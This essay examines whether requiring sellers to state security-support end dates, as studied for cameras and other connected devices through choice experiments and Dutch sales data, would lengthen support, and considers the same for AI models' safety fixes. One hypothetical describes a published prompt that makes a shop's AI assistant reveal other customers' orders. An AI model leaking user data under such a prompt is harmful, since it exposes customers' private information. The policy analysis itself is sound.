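# Mandatory disclosure of security-support end dates for AI models, and the evidence from labels on connected devices

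## What a support end date is and how stating it could change what sellers do

A shopper is choosing between two internet-connected home cameras that each cost about €120 and record in full HD. Both boxes list the field of view and frame rate, but neither lists how long the maker intends to fix security flaws in the camera's software, which is two years for one camera and six for the other. The shopper therefore decides on price and picture quality, and may buy the camera that will get no security fixes after two years.

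Some governments now require makers of connected devices to tell buyers how long they will provide security fixes. AI models also need fixes after they are sold. Could a government require AI developers to state, at purchase or sign-up, how long a model will receive safety fixes and how quickly they will deal with reported weaknesses, and would this change what developers do? No known law requires such a statement for AI models as such. The evidence comes from cameras and other household devices, so any conclusion about AI is an inference.

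### The terms

A security update is a software change that repairs a security problem the maker has found or someone has reported, a definition close to the one in techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, a trade association's guide to the British law on connected devices. The support period is the time during which a seller promises security updates, and the support end date is the calendar date on which that period ends. The British *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) define the support period as a minimum length of time "with an end date". The date matters because a promised number of years is ambiguous unless buyers know when the count starts. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection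 agency, searched the product pages of 184 connected devices. Some makers promised a number of years from the release date, but the staff had trouble finding that date.

Fix time is how long a seller takes, or promises to take, to repair a reported weakness. A long support period gives little protection if repairs come late. McFadden, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, mention a manufacturer, Xiongmai, that left flaws in its devices unfixed for seven months after learning of them. Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, proposed a compulsory label showing both the support end date and the fix time, which they call "provisioning time", and give 30 days as an example of a promised fix time.

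An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A model version is a dated release that customers can select by name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Customers who build their own services on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The retirement date is the date after which a hosted model no longer answers requests. A safety fix is any change the developer makes to a deployed model, or to the software around it, that makes the model less vulnerable to attack or misuse or less likely to behave harmfully. Open-weight models are a separate case because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot update or withdraw other people's copies.

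AI developers publish retirement dates, but a model can keep running after the fixes stop. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the status of its Claude models, defines a "Legacy" model as one that "will no longer receive updates and might be deprecated in the future". Requests to a "Retired" model fail. Suppose an online shop runs its customer-service assistant on a model that becomes Legacy in March and retires the following January. In June, somebody publishes a prompt that gets the assistant to reveal other customers' orders. The model still answers every request, but its Legacy status gives the shop no reason to expect a fix. No Claude model had Legacy status in November 2026, and Anthropic does not say what "updates" covers.

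### Why the market supplies too little support

The usual explanation starts with the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where owners know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, x, and a buyer would value the same car at 1.5x, so both could gain from a sale. But at any single price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2. Buyers value that average at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, so none will pay p. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and this continues until no car sells.

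Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applies the argument to computer security. In its example, half the cars for sale are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and the price starts at $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are left.

The same reasoning applies to the cameras. In an invented example, four extra years of updates cost the maker €25 per camera and are worth €40 to the shopper. Both gain if the shopper pays €30 more for the camera with the extra updates. But a shopper who can't tell which camera that is will pay the same for either, so the maker who spends the €25 never gets it back.

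A used car's condition is already a fact on the day of sale, but a seller can later decide not to provide future support. An honest description of the seller's present intentions is therefore not enough, and a support end date has to work as a guarantee. Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the institutions that arise to counter uncertainty about quality. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time.

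The lemons story does not easily explain why so few makers advertise their support periods, since a maker offering six years of support could print that on the box. FTC staff searched 184 product pages for up to three minutes each and found neither a support period nor an end date on 163 of them. For 30 of those 163 products, they found the information through a web search elsewhere on the manufacturer's site, often in the help pages. Makers may expect no reward for stating the figure because shoppers have nothing to compare it with, or shoppers may not care about it. The FTC staff's findings fit either explanation, but a compulsory label would help only if the first is largely right.

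The other market failure is that insecure devices can harm people other than their owners, however well informed buyers are. In 2016 attackers used the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household devices, to flood the internet company Dyn with traffic. According to McFadden and colleagues, the attack took dozens of sites offline for a day, including Amazon, Spotify and Twitter. Many of the devices' owners may never have noticed. Morgner and colleagues ask why a buyer in Latin America, where thousands of the Mirai devices were, would pay extra for updates that protect businesses in the United States. Anderson reports that the economist Hal Varian had argued years earlier that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution, since the people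 who connect them do not bear the full consequences.

A label can address only shoppers' lack of information about what they are buying. It gives them no new reason to pay for the safety of strangers. McFadden and colleagues take much the same view, crediting labels with easing the information problem and looking to government measures such as mandated security requirements to correct for harm to third parties. Updates that protect the buyer also give outsiders some protection, because the update that stops an intruder from watching a living room through a camera also keeps that camera out of a botnet.

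If the analogy carries over to AI, the harms from an unrepaired model divide in the same way. The online shop has its own reasons to want a fix for the trick that exposes its customers' orders, but much less reason to pay for one that stops strangers from using the same model to write fraudulent emails.

### How a date could work through buyers

For a printed date to lengthen support by way of the market, five things have to happen in order:

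1. The seller shows the date where people compare products.
2. Buyers notice it, understand it and prefer a later one.
3. Sales shift towards products with later dates, or those products fetch a higher price.
4. Sellers see the shift and lengthen their support periods.
5. They keep the promise, with fixes that work, until the date arrives.

Stating a support end date won't change what sellers do if any step between the two fails, and such failures are easy to find. Of the 21 pages in the FTC study that mentioned support, some put the information in a Q&A list or a small-print footnote, and some used phrases such as "as long as your device is fully operational", which shoppers can't compare with a date.

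It is harder to predict whether buyers would care. Morgner and colleagues note that many people dislike updates because earlier ones rearranged the screen or removed a function. McFadden and colleagues add that people judge small risks badly and put off security chores. Energy labels are an encouraging precedent, since shoppers recognise, understand and act on them. But Garg objects in *A Lemon by Any Other Label* that security, unlike energy, has no unit. Morgner and colleagues chose their two measures partly for this reason, since anyone can compare two dates and no laboratory has to test the camera first.

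A support end date is simple, but it measures the maker's willingness to repair a product and is a poor guide to how secure the product is today. A badly built camera with six years of updates may be a worse buy than a well-built one with fewer. Makers might even test less before release because they can patch later. Morgner and colleagues raise this worry and answer that such conduct would damage the brand and leave the maker with many urgent repairs. They offer no evidence for this answer and leave the question to future work.

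A disclosure rule could also lead sellers to shorten support. Longer support is profitable only if the extra sales cover the cost of keeping engineers on old software. Where they do not, a rule that turns customary support into a binding promise gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A camera maker that has patched its products for five years without promising to might print two years on the label so that it is free to stop earlier, and then see no reason to continue past that date.

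### How a date could work without attentive buyers

A published date is also a written commitment, and people other than individual shoppers, such as reviewers and procurement staff, can hold the seller to it. McFadden and colleagues point out that a reviewer without security training may praise an insecure product, because judging features such as the update mechanism takes expertise. The same reviewer could still copy support end dates into a comparison table. Procurement staff can write a minimum support end date into a tender and reject bids that miss it. McFadden and colleagues want governments to set security requirements for their own purchases. They expect some of the benefit to reach ordinary consumers, since a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one secure version than two.

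A stated end date gives regulators a claim to check. Under US law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. The FTC staff found one product page that promised "lifetime" support, while the manufacturer's own support page showed that security updates had stopped in 2021. They could spot the contradiction only because the company had put its claims in writing. The staff also say that not stating an end date may itself break the law, as a deceptive omission or as an unfair practice that causes substantial harm buyers cannot reasonably avoid, though this would depend on the facts of each case.

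Morgner and colleagues would also build enforcement into the label. In their scheme, the maker's promised fix time starts when a researcher reports a flaw, possibly through a public platform. If the maker misses the deadline, or issues a patch that does not work or seriously slows the product, the customer has a right to compensation. An authority settles disputes and can impose sanctions. The scheme would also address a cause of weak security that McFadden and colleagues treat separately: manufacturers ordinarily pay nothing when somebody breaks into their products.

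Enforcement can only hold a seller to the support period it promised. A company that promises one year of support and provides it has done nothing wrong, even though its customers have no support from the second year. Enforcement therefore leads to longer support periods only if shoppers, reviewers or purchasing departments reject short ones.

### Disclosure rules, minimum-support rules and voluntary labels

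The possible interventions are easiest to tell apart by how each would affect a maker that wants to sell a camera with no updates.

Under a disclosure rule, a maker may sell a camera without security support but has to tell buyers that it is unsupported. The label that Morgner and colleagues propose would read "no security updates guaranteed" or something similar. The state avoids the difficult calculation of how long support should last, but the unsupported camera stays on sale.

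A minimum-support rule takes that camera off the market by setting the shortest support period allowed. This protects inattentive buyers and third parties, up to the length the law sets. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the length. McFadden and colleagues warn that security minimums can raise prices and put people off useful devices, and that a regulator will struggle to find the level at which the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They would use detailed mandatory requirements only after milder measures have failed.

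When a label is voluntary, a maker can leave it off. Finland runs a voluntary scheme in which a lock symbol marks products that meet a set standard. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues that Garg describes, participants were more likely to choose a device with no label than one with the lowest security grade. A company with a short support period would then do better to leave the label off, and a shopper comparing two cameras would not learn which one has only two years of support left.

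## Choice experiments on update labels

A compulsory label will not lengthen support if shoppers read the date but still buy the cheaper product. Researchers in Germany, Britain, Australia and the United States have tested whether update support affects people's choices by showing them invented products and asking which they would buy. Respondents strongly avoided products without updates, but their interest in longer support varied much more from product to product. None of the experiments shows whether respondents would have noticed the label in a shop.

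### The German study

Morgner and colleagues wanted a label that needs no outside testing, because testing is slow and expensive and makers might pick the laboratory with the most relaxed standards. Their label therefore carries only two promises from the maker: when support will end and the longest a fix will take.

They ran a choice-based conjoint analysis, a standard market research method, to find out whether shoppers would use the label. People can say that security matters to them without giving anything up for it. In a conjoint survey, respondents see several invented products side by side, each with its own price, features and label, and pick the one they would buy, so they have to trade security against other things. The combinations change from question to question, which lets a statistical model estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. Researchers call these estimates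 utilities. They have no natural unit, and only the differences between them are meaningful.

Morgner and colleagues wanted one product that people see as a security risk and one that they don't. Thirty people rated eight kinds of smart device for security risk, and another 30 rated them for general appeal. The home camera and the weather station had similar ratings for appeal but very different ratings for risk. Further ratings from 29 people helped the researchers choose five ordinary attributes for each product, to appear on the label with the support end date and the fix time. For the camera, the five were price, resolution, field of view, frame rate and zoom. Prices ran from €100 to €160 in steps of €20. The support end date was "none", two years away or six years away, and the fix time was "none", 10 days or 30 days.

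The main survey was completed in December 2018 by 1,466 people from a German crowdworking site, of whom 731 answered about the camera and 735 about the weather station. They first read an explanation of every attribute except price, then took a quiz and received a second explanation after any wrong answer. Each person then made ten choices between four products, with the option to decline all four.

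The main result is a set of percentages for how much each attribute contributed to people's choices:

| Attribute | Home camera | Weather station |
|---|---|---|
| Support end date | 31% | 20% |
| Price | 15% | 17% |
| Fix time | 14% | 16% |
| Highest-ranked other feature | 12% (resolution) | 16% (rain and wind sensor) |

The support end date came first for both products. For the camera, it counted twice as much as price.

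Morgner and colleagues also grouped respondents with similar preferences. Across these groups, the end date made up 8% to 35% of the choice and the fix time 7% to 25%. The highest and lowest figures all come from the weather station. In one group of 221 people, the two label attributes made up 60% of the choice and price only 6%. In the largest group, 332 people who were on average the youngest and had the lowest incomes, price made up 30%, the end date 8% and the fix time 7%. So nearly half the weather-station respondents would give a maker little reward for longer support. Such products can still end up in a botnet like Mirai, which used digital video recorders. Morgner and colleagues suggest campaigns to explain risks that fall on people other than the owner.

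### What "relative importance" measures

It is tempting to read the 31% as a measure of how much people want long support, but the calculation behind it is more limited. For each respondent, the model takes the gap in utility between an attribute's best and worst levels and divides it by the sum of these gaps for all the attributes:

importance = (best level − worst level) ÷ sum of the same difference over all attributes

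The score therefore depends on which levels the researchers chose to show. Suppose a shopper is choosing a camera on three attributes. A price of €100 instead of €160 is worth 60 points to her, so each point is worth one euro. Full HD instead of HD is worth 40 points, and six years of updates instead of two are worth 50. A second survey adds cameras with no updates, which she rates 100 points below those with two years.

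| Attribute | Gap, two or six years | Importance | Gap, none, two or six years | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 40% | 60 | 24% |
| Resolution | 40 | 27% | 40 | 16% |
| Support end date | 50 | 33% | 150 | 60% |

The end date's importance rises from 33% to 60%, although the shopper's tastes are the same in both surveys. She would pay €50 for the four extra years in either case.

The German figures show the same effect. For the camera, the average utilities were −112 for no updates, 14 for two years and 98 for six. The step from none to two years accounts for 126 of the 210 points between the lowest and highest values. For the weather station, that step accounts for three quarters of the gap. Without the "none" level, the gap for the end date would have been about the same as the gap for price for the camera (83 points against 81), and about a third as large for the weather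 station (34 against 100).

Morgner and colleagues had good reason to include "none", since their compulsory label would tell shoppers when a maker guarantees no updates. They were surprised that unfamiliar attributes scored so highly and suggest that explicitly mentioning missing updates may have put people off. They take this as an argument for making the label compulsory. The finding supports a rule that exposes unsupported products, but it is weaker evidence that a maker already offering two years of updates would gain by offering six.

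The choice of prices matters for the same reason. In October 2018, the researchers found home cameras on Amazon priced from €50 to €179. They started their range at €100 because they thought that mixing two-digit and three-digit prices would exaggerate the importance of price. That precaution is reasonable, but a narrower range also makes price look less important relative to everything else.

The split between the end date and the fix time may be less certain than it appears in the table. The survey left out combinations that made no sense, such as a product with no updates and a 30-day fix time. If a fix time of "none" also appeared only on products without updates, the choices alone cannot show how much people disliked each one, and the split would depend on how the model divided the combined effect. The combined figure of 45% for the camera would still hold.

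### What buyers would trade for a later date

The published utilities allow a rough estimate of how much more a maker could charge for longer support. For the camera, increasing updates from two years to six adds 83 points, and cutting the price from €160 to €100 adds 81. Other things equal, the average respondent rated a €160 camera with six years of updates about as highly as a €100 camera with two.

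For the weather station, the four extra years of support add only 34 points. Raising the price from €100 to €120 subtracts 23 points, and raising it to €140 subtracts another 30, so the extra years are worth about €27. By the same calculation, a 10-day fix time rather than a 30-day one is worth about €40 for the camera and €22 for the weather station.

The maker in the earlier example spends €25 per device on four extra years of updates, so the extra support would be clearly profitable at €60 but barely profitable at €27. But Morgner and colleagues warn that conjoint surveys of this kind are not suited to measuring exactly what people would pay. The figures are also averages over customers who differ greatly.

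Two of each respondent's ten questions were the same for everyone, which allows a simpler check. In one, respondents chose among four cameras, and 6.6% picked the one without guaranteed updates. In the other, that camera had six years of updates and a 10-day fix time, and 53.4% picked it over the same three alternatives. For the weather station, the share rose from 9.5% to 32.7%. People clearly responded to the label, but these questions compare only the best possible label with the worst, so they cannot show how two years of updates would have done against six.

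### Labels in Britain and Australia

Morgner and colleagues put label information on every product. Two other studies also included unlabelled products, which shoppers see now and would often see under a voluntary scheme.

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, showed about 2,900 people in Britain labelled and unlabelled cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearables. The products differed only in price, features and label. Each person saw one of seven labels. Some labels gave a grade from A to G, one was a seal of approval, and others gave information including a support end date.

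The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the label doubled the odds of someone choosing the product, and a ratio below 1 means it lowered those odds.

| Label, compared with no label | Average odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Updates until December 2022, no data sharing, security icon | 5.5 |
| Updates until December 2022, no data sharing | 5.2 |
| Grade A | 3.6 |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 |
| Grade D | 2.2 |
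| Updates until December 2019, data shared with third parties | 2.1 |
| Grade G | 0.8 |

Premium features had a larger effect than any label, with an average ratio of about 12. But respondents would have paid about £42 extra for the most popular label on a £100 camera, close to the £48 they would have paid for premium features.

The label with the earlier date doubled the odds of a sale compared with no label, even though it was designed to be unattractive. Only the G grade deterred people, and that effect was statistically clear only for cameras. The study cannot show what three more years of support are worth, because the labels with the later date also promised not to share data and no respondent saw both dates to compare them.

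The Australian government's behavioural economics team came closer to testing the date by itself. For *Stay Smart*, Breckenridge, McCormick and colleagues (2022) had 5,943 Australians shop for a television, a watch, a home hub or a light bulb. One group saw support end dates in plain text, another saw the same dates with a shield icon, and a third saw a graded shield. A label raised the chance that someone would choose a product by 13 to 19 percentage points. The graded shield had the largest effect, but the dates also made people more likely to choose a product, and people preferred later dates.

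The researchers included one date, June 2021, that had already passed when the survey ran in July. When the label showed this date in plain text, respondents were no more likely to choose the product than one with no label. When the label added the shield icon, they were 4 points more likely to choose it. Some respondents were evidently reacting to the icon rather than the date beside it.

### An experiment with money at stake

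Respondents in all these surveys could choose the more expensive camera without paying for it. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to give the choices financial consequences. They told 130 Americans that a well-known manufacturer was about to release a new smart speaker or smoke detector, priced at $60, and offered them discount coupons for it. In one list of questions, participants chose between a $35 coupon for a device with no security updates and a coupon for a device with automatic updates. The second coupon started at $35 and fell by $5 a row to $10. Someone who still chose the device with updates when its coupon was worth $20 was giving up $15 to get them.

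The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice, so a participant who exaggerated could miss a discount they would rather have had. The offer was fictitious. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and paid everyone a $10 bonus.

Participants would pay about $12, a fifth of the device's price, to have automatic updates instead of none. The researchers measured this against ending the use of personal data for personalisation, an improvement that participants valued at roughly nothing. Compared with no updates, manual updates were worth about as much as automatic ones. When participants compared the two directly, they valued automatic updates at about $6 more on average, but 32% preferred manual ones, often because they wanted control or distrusted the company. The experiment makes it more credible that people will pay for updates, but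 it did not vary how long the updates would last, so it did not measure the value of a later end date.

Fifty other participants compared three versions of the speaker. The first had a label listing good security and privacy practices, the second had no disclosure, and the third had a label listing bad practices, including a lack of updates. Compared with the second version, participants would pay about $34 more for the first and $23 less for the third. Fifteen explained that they assumed a product with no disclosure was much like others on the market.

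This seems to contradict the British result, where an unattractive label was better than none. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The American label explicitly listed the speaker as having no updates and no access control, and the researchers analysed only participants who correctly answered questions about the meaning of every entry. By contrast, "Updates until December 2019" can look like a benefit to someone with no later date to compare it with.

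If this explanation is right, a company offering one or two years of support could print the end date on a voluntary label and perhaps gain sales. Only a company offering no support would do better to leave the label off. Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend mandatory labels because makers with bad practices could otherwise choose not to disclose them.

### From the survey to the shop

People may not buy what they choose in a survey. Johnson and colleagues warned respondents about this beforehand to try to reduce it. Breckenridge and colleagues cite research suggesting that choice experiments predict individual behaviour correctly about 80% of the time, and that surveys like theirs overstate what people will pay by around 21%. They estimated that Australians would pay $322 to $377 extra for a television with a security label. Correcting for a 21% overstatement still leaves about $270 to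 $310.

Those amounts also look out of proportion to the risk. Respondents who shopped for light bulbs would pay only $8 to $10 extra for a labelled one, but an insecure television is unlikely to do nearly 40 times as much harm as an insecure bulb. For all four products, the extra amount is between a fifth and a third of the middle of the survey's price range. Respondents may have been treating security as worth some share of the price, whatever the product. If so, the dollar figures are weak evidence of how much they value protection.

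A bigger problem is that these experiments draw participants' attention to security and privacy information, and paying people for honest answers does not fix that. Morgner and colleagues explained the label and tested people on it before the first choice. In the main part of their study, Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked about one security or privacy feature at a time, so participants were unlikely to miss it. Real buyers often overlook these features. Most of the 24 device owners whom Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019) interviewed for *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior* had not considered privacy or security before buying.

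The Australian respondents were given no explanation of the labels. About 85% understood that a date label meant security updates until that date, but 33% also thought it extended the warranty, and 20% thought the device would stop working on that day. If an AI developer published a support end date, people would similarly confuse it with the retirement date, when a hosted model does stop working. *An Informative Security and Privacy "Nutrition" Label* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a few participants thought a device without updates was more secure. One reasoned that it "must be providing maximum security already".

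A short label is at least easy to read. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 500 people try four label designs for light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. Participants first expected the most detailed labels to help them most, but after comparing actual products they moved towards designs that took less effort to read. This favours a single date over a long list of security features, provided people see the date. Breckenridge and colleagues think people could easily miss a date in plain text among the other details on a box.

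The invented products also lacked most of what shoppers normally look at. The British and Australian surveys showed only price, features and a label. The German survey showed seven attributes, but no brand, customer reviews or advertising. Morgner and colleagues describe an earlier German government study of a label showing how many years a product would last. Shoppers in that simulation noticed the label, but it influenced them less than price and brand. The comparison is loose because the label concerned durability, not security, but it suggests that an update label would influence shoppers less in a shop than in a survey without brands.

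All the respondents were choosing household goods for themselves. A company choosing an AI model may have staff whose job is to read the terms, so shoppers' inattention to labels is a weaker objection in that case. A shopper's willingness to pay €60 more for a camera also doesn't indicate what that company would pay.

Morgner and colleagues answer that they could not have studied real purchases because no suitable products guaranteed security updates when they ran their survey. Johnson and colleagues similarly note that the labels they tested did not yet exist, and call a study of real purchases the logical next step once they do. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) have since studied device sales and report a boost linked to security and privacy information, though they say its exact causes remain unclear.

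## The Dutch rule and sales in one online store

Since 2020 the Dutch consumer regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), has pressed large online stores to tell buyers how long smart devices will get updates. A leading Dutch retailer has given researchers its sales figures, so they can study real purchases.

### An existing duty applied to updates

ACM relied on an existing law that required Dutch sellers to tell consumers a product's main characteristics before a sale. In late 2019, it announced in *Consumers are entitled to information before buying smart devices* that these characteristics included the update policy, and that sellers who left it out could face a fine.

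*Onderzoek domotica-apparatuur* (2024), a study of home devices by the research firm Dialogic for ACM and the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure (RDI), sets out the legal reasoning. Articles 6:230l (shops) and 6:230m (distance sales) of the Dutch Civil Code require sellers to describe a product's main characteristics clearly. The researchers count the update policy among these because an ordinary buyer needs to know which updates to expect and for how long. Leaving it out is a misleading omission under article 6:193d, and a buyer who might otherwise have chosen differently can cancel the contract. Putting the information several clicks away does not satisfy the duty. This is the researchers' interpretation, which the regulators have not adopted.

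The resulting disclosure rule has no set format and no minimum length. In 2022 Dutch law added a duty to supply updates for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect them. A government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publication service, describes an exception for cases where the seller points out that there will be no updates and the buyer agrees.

ACM checked the large online sellers, found that they told buyers too little, and reminded them of their duty to inform buyers. According to ACM's *Consumers are now better informed about updates when purchasing smart devices*, bol.com, Coolblue and MediaMarkt had improved their product pages for many devices by October 2020. ACM's *Better information about updates when purchasing a smart device* reports that sellers complained that manufacturers did not always send them the information, so ACM also asked trade associations to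 remind their members.

The investigation of Amazon ended in 2021. ACM's *Amazon.nl now informs customers about updates when purchasing smart devices* reports that Amazon had asked its 50 largest suppliers for details about updates, and that it now states, for every smart device it sells itself, "whether there is any information about updates". That wording leaves a large gap, because a page that lists the update period as "unavailable" arguably complies.

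### What shoppers could see in 2023

Vetrivel and colleagues looked at the product pages between May and July 2023, about three years after the stores' first changes. They started from 469 devices that the Dutch consumer association, the Consumentenbond, had tested: 130 cameras, 174 printers, 31 speakers and 134 watches. They searched for these on Amazon.nl and at the retailer that had supplied the sales data. They call this retailer Winkel, Dutch for "shop", because it wanted to stay anonymous. Some devices had several pages for different colours, sellers or bundles.

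| Update information | Winkel (505 pages) | Amazon.nl (455 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 113 (22%) | 54 (12%) |
| Partial | 161 (32%) | not applicable |
| None | 231 (46%) | 401 (88%) |

Amazon shows the date support ends, while Winkel shows a length of support, such as "at least 24 months after the date of introduction", and lists the month and year of introduction in separate fields. Shoppers need all three to work out the end date. A page with some fields missing might give the length without the starting point, as FTC staff found on American product pages. The count also makes Amazon look better than it should, because six of its 54 dates had already passed and one was 1 January 2099.

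The two stores had 417 product links for devices that both sold. Only 18, or 4%, had complete information at both stores, and the stated periods differed for all 18. Amazon gave April 2030 for 14 of them, while Winkel mostly promised at least 24 months from introduction. Both statements can be true because Winkel states a minimum. But for a camera introduced in January 2022, Winkel would promise updates until at least January 2024 and Amazon until April 2030.

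### The store between maker and buyer

Shoppers may never see a support end date that a maker has published, because the store has to add it to the product page. Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán collected a much larger set of pages for *Missing, Present and Conflicting* between December 2024 and May 2025. The share of pages that gave a support period varied by device type, from 33% to 64% at bol.com, 0% to 92% at Coolblue and 0% to 4% at Amazon.nl. These figures are higher than the earlier ones partly because they include pages with no introduction date. For cameras at bol.com, the share falls from 62% to 36% if all three fields must be complete.

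The Dutch retailers still did far better than stores that ACM had not pressed. Temu's pages had no update information, and only 0.3% of the pages on six European Amazon sites gave a date. heise online's *Smartphones & Co.: Online retailers still mostly ignore new update obligation* reports that a German consumer advice centre checked two smartphones at each of ten online stores in late 2023. None of the stores, which included MediaMarkt's German site, stated an update period. ACM's attention seems to have made a difference, but mainly at the stores it dealt with. Dialogic found that staff in physical shops gave buyers less information than websites did, even when the researchers asked for the minimum update period.

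The support periods that stores state are also not always accurate. In the later study, Vetrivel and colleagues found 60 camera, speaker and watch models for which both bol.com and Coolblue stated a support period, and the periods differed for 32 of them. Listings within bol.com also conflicted. Of its 30 listings for the Apple Watch Ultra, 13 gave a period of 24 months and the other 17 gave 48.

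Stores also tended to promise less than makers did. Coolblue's period differed from the maker's for 12 of 15 cameras and was shorter for 11 of those 12. Google promised its smart speakers at least five years of security updates, but bol.com listed 12 to 36 months. Coolblue's customer service told the researchers that its periods came from "internal case studies". Caution would explain the shorter periods, because what a seller tells a buyer becomes part of the contract, and a store may be held responsible for overstating the period but not for understating it. This gives some support to the worry that a disclosure rule leads to shorter promises, although here the caution seems to come from the retailers rather than the makers.

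An AI developer that sells API access on its own website would avoid this problem, but one that sells through another company's cloud platform might not.

*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) extends a similar duty to shops across the European Union, starting in September 2026 according to *Guarantees, repairs, software updates*, a BPCC guide for retailers. Shops must state the minimum period for which the maker commits to provide updates, but only if the maker has made it available, and they don't have to search the maker's website for it. The directive also covers digital services sold to consumers, which may include chatbot subscriptions, though the seller has no period to state if the provider has never committed to one.

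### Sales at Winkel

Winkel supplied monthly sales from January 2019 to August 2023 for 385 of the tested devices. Its figures follow the national market fairly well, at least for cameras and watches. Vetrivel and colleagues used each device's total sales in a regression, which estimates how sales vary with one characteristic while holding others constant. The other characteristics were price, the Consumentenbond's ratings for overall quality and for security and privacy, and the user ratings and number of reviews at both stores. The regression also included a separate baseline for each type of device, since typical printers and watches sell in different numbers.

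In a model of this kind, each characteristic multiplies expected sales:

log(expected sales) = a + b₁ × (complete information) + b₂ × (price) + …

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives its incidence rate ratio, the number by which expected sales are multiplied. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For complete update information at Winkel, b₁ is about 0.525 and the ratio is 1.69, which is the 69% increase that the researchers report. If a device would otherwise sell 1,000 units, the model predicts that a similar one with complete information would sell 1,690.

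| Update information | Ratio for sales at Winkel | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complete at Winkel | 1.69 | 0.065 |
| Partial at Winkel | 1.10 | 0.768 |
| None at Winkel | 0.79 | 0.444 |
| Complete at Amazon.nl | 0.87 | 0.590 |
| None at Amazon.nl | 0.66 | 0.042 |

The p-value of 0.065 means that, if complete information had no connection with sales, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from 1 about 6.5% of the time. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The regression had 302 observations. Working backwards from the p-value gives a 95% range of roughly 0.97 to 2.95, so the data are compatible with anywhere from slightly lower sales to nearly three times as many.

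The paper also does not identify the baseline for the 69%. It reports a ratio for each of its three groups of Winkel's pages, so the baseline must be a fourth group. Dividing one ratio by another cancels out this unknown baseline. By that calculation, devices with complete information sold about 2.1 times as many units as those with none, and about 1.5 times as many as those with partial information, though the paper gives no margin of error for either comparison.

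A more important limitation for the argument about longer support is that the regression records only whether the information was there, so a page listing one year of updates counts the same as a page listing five. Vetrivel and colleagues say their result agrees with the German label experiment, but that experiment varied the date itself.

### Other explanations for the 69%

The researchers avoid claiming that shoppers saw the support period and felt reassured. That is the simplest explanation, but several features of the data suggest other causes.

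One explanation is that some makers are better organised. A company that sends complete product data to stores may also have a well-known brand and a bigger advertising budget, and the regression does not control for brand. The Amazon figures support this explanation, because devices with a date on Amazon's page sold about 1.3 times as many units *at Winkel* as devices without one (0.87 ÷ 0.66). Some shoppers may read Amazon's page and then buy at Winkel, but the Amazon date seems more likely to reflect something else about the product or its maker.

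The expert ratings seem to support it too. Devices with complete information at Winkel had an average update rating of 6.4 out of 10, against 4.7 for partial information and 5.1 for none. At Amazon the averages were 5.9 with a date and 5.2 without. The researchers conclude that whether a page has the information reflects the maker's general update practices, so shoppers could treat it as a sign of quality. However, the rating mainly measures how clear the maker is about the availability of updates, and clearer makers would be expected to have fuller product pages. The mix of products could also explain much of the gap. Cameras had the highest average update rating, 7, and nearly half of their pages at Winkel were complete. Watches had the lowest, 4, and most of their pages were partial.

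Another possibility is that stores and sellers take more care over the pages of products that sell well. Sales would then lead to complete information, and a well-kept page might also have better photographs and descriptions. The weak result for partial pages fits this explanation, because many of them gave the length of support and lacked only the introduction date. If the promise of updates attracted shoppers, these pages should have gained some sales too, but their ratio of 1.10 is indistinguishable from 1.

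Timing weakens the link further. The researchers saw the pages in mid-2023 but counted sales from January 2019, before ACM had announced its checks, so some buyers cannot have seen the information. The regression also does not control directly for how long each device had been on sale. Controlling for the number of reviews partly makes up for this, but if update information raised sales, it would also have raised the number of reviews, and the control would hide part of the effect.

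The study's other main result is similarly hard to explain. In the model without update information, devices that experts rated about 1.5 points higher for security and privacy had 56% more sales, though the association was weaker for expensive devices. Yet most product pages gave shoppers little indication of how secure a device was, and user ratings did not follow the expert ratings. Some buyers may have read the Consumentenbond's tests. Otherwise, secure devices probably sold better because of other qualities that shoppers could see, and the same could be true of devices with complete update information.

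Winkel's monthly figures would allow a stronger test if researchers knew when each product page began showing the support information. They could then compare a camera's sales before and after the change with sales of similar cameras whose pages stayed the same.

### Whether makers lengthened support

The sales study does not follow support periods over time, so it cannot show whether any maker responded by offering more. In the later data, the most common periods for cameras at both bol.com and Coolblue were still 12 and 24 months. Without figures from before 2020, nobody can tell whether that is an improvement. The stores' habit of understating support would also weaken any incentive to offer longer periods. If a maker extends support from two years to five but the store still lists two, the maker pays for three more years that shoppers do not see in the listing.

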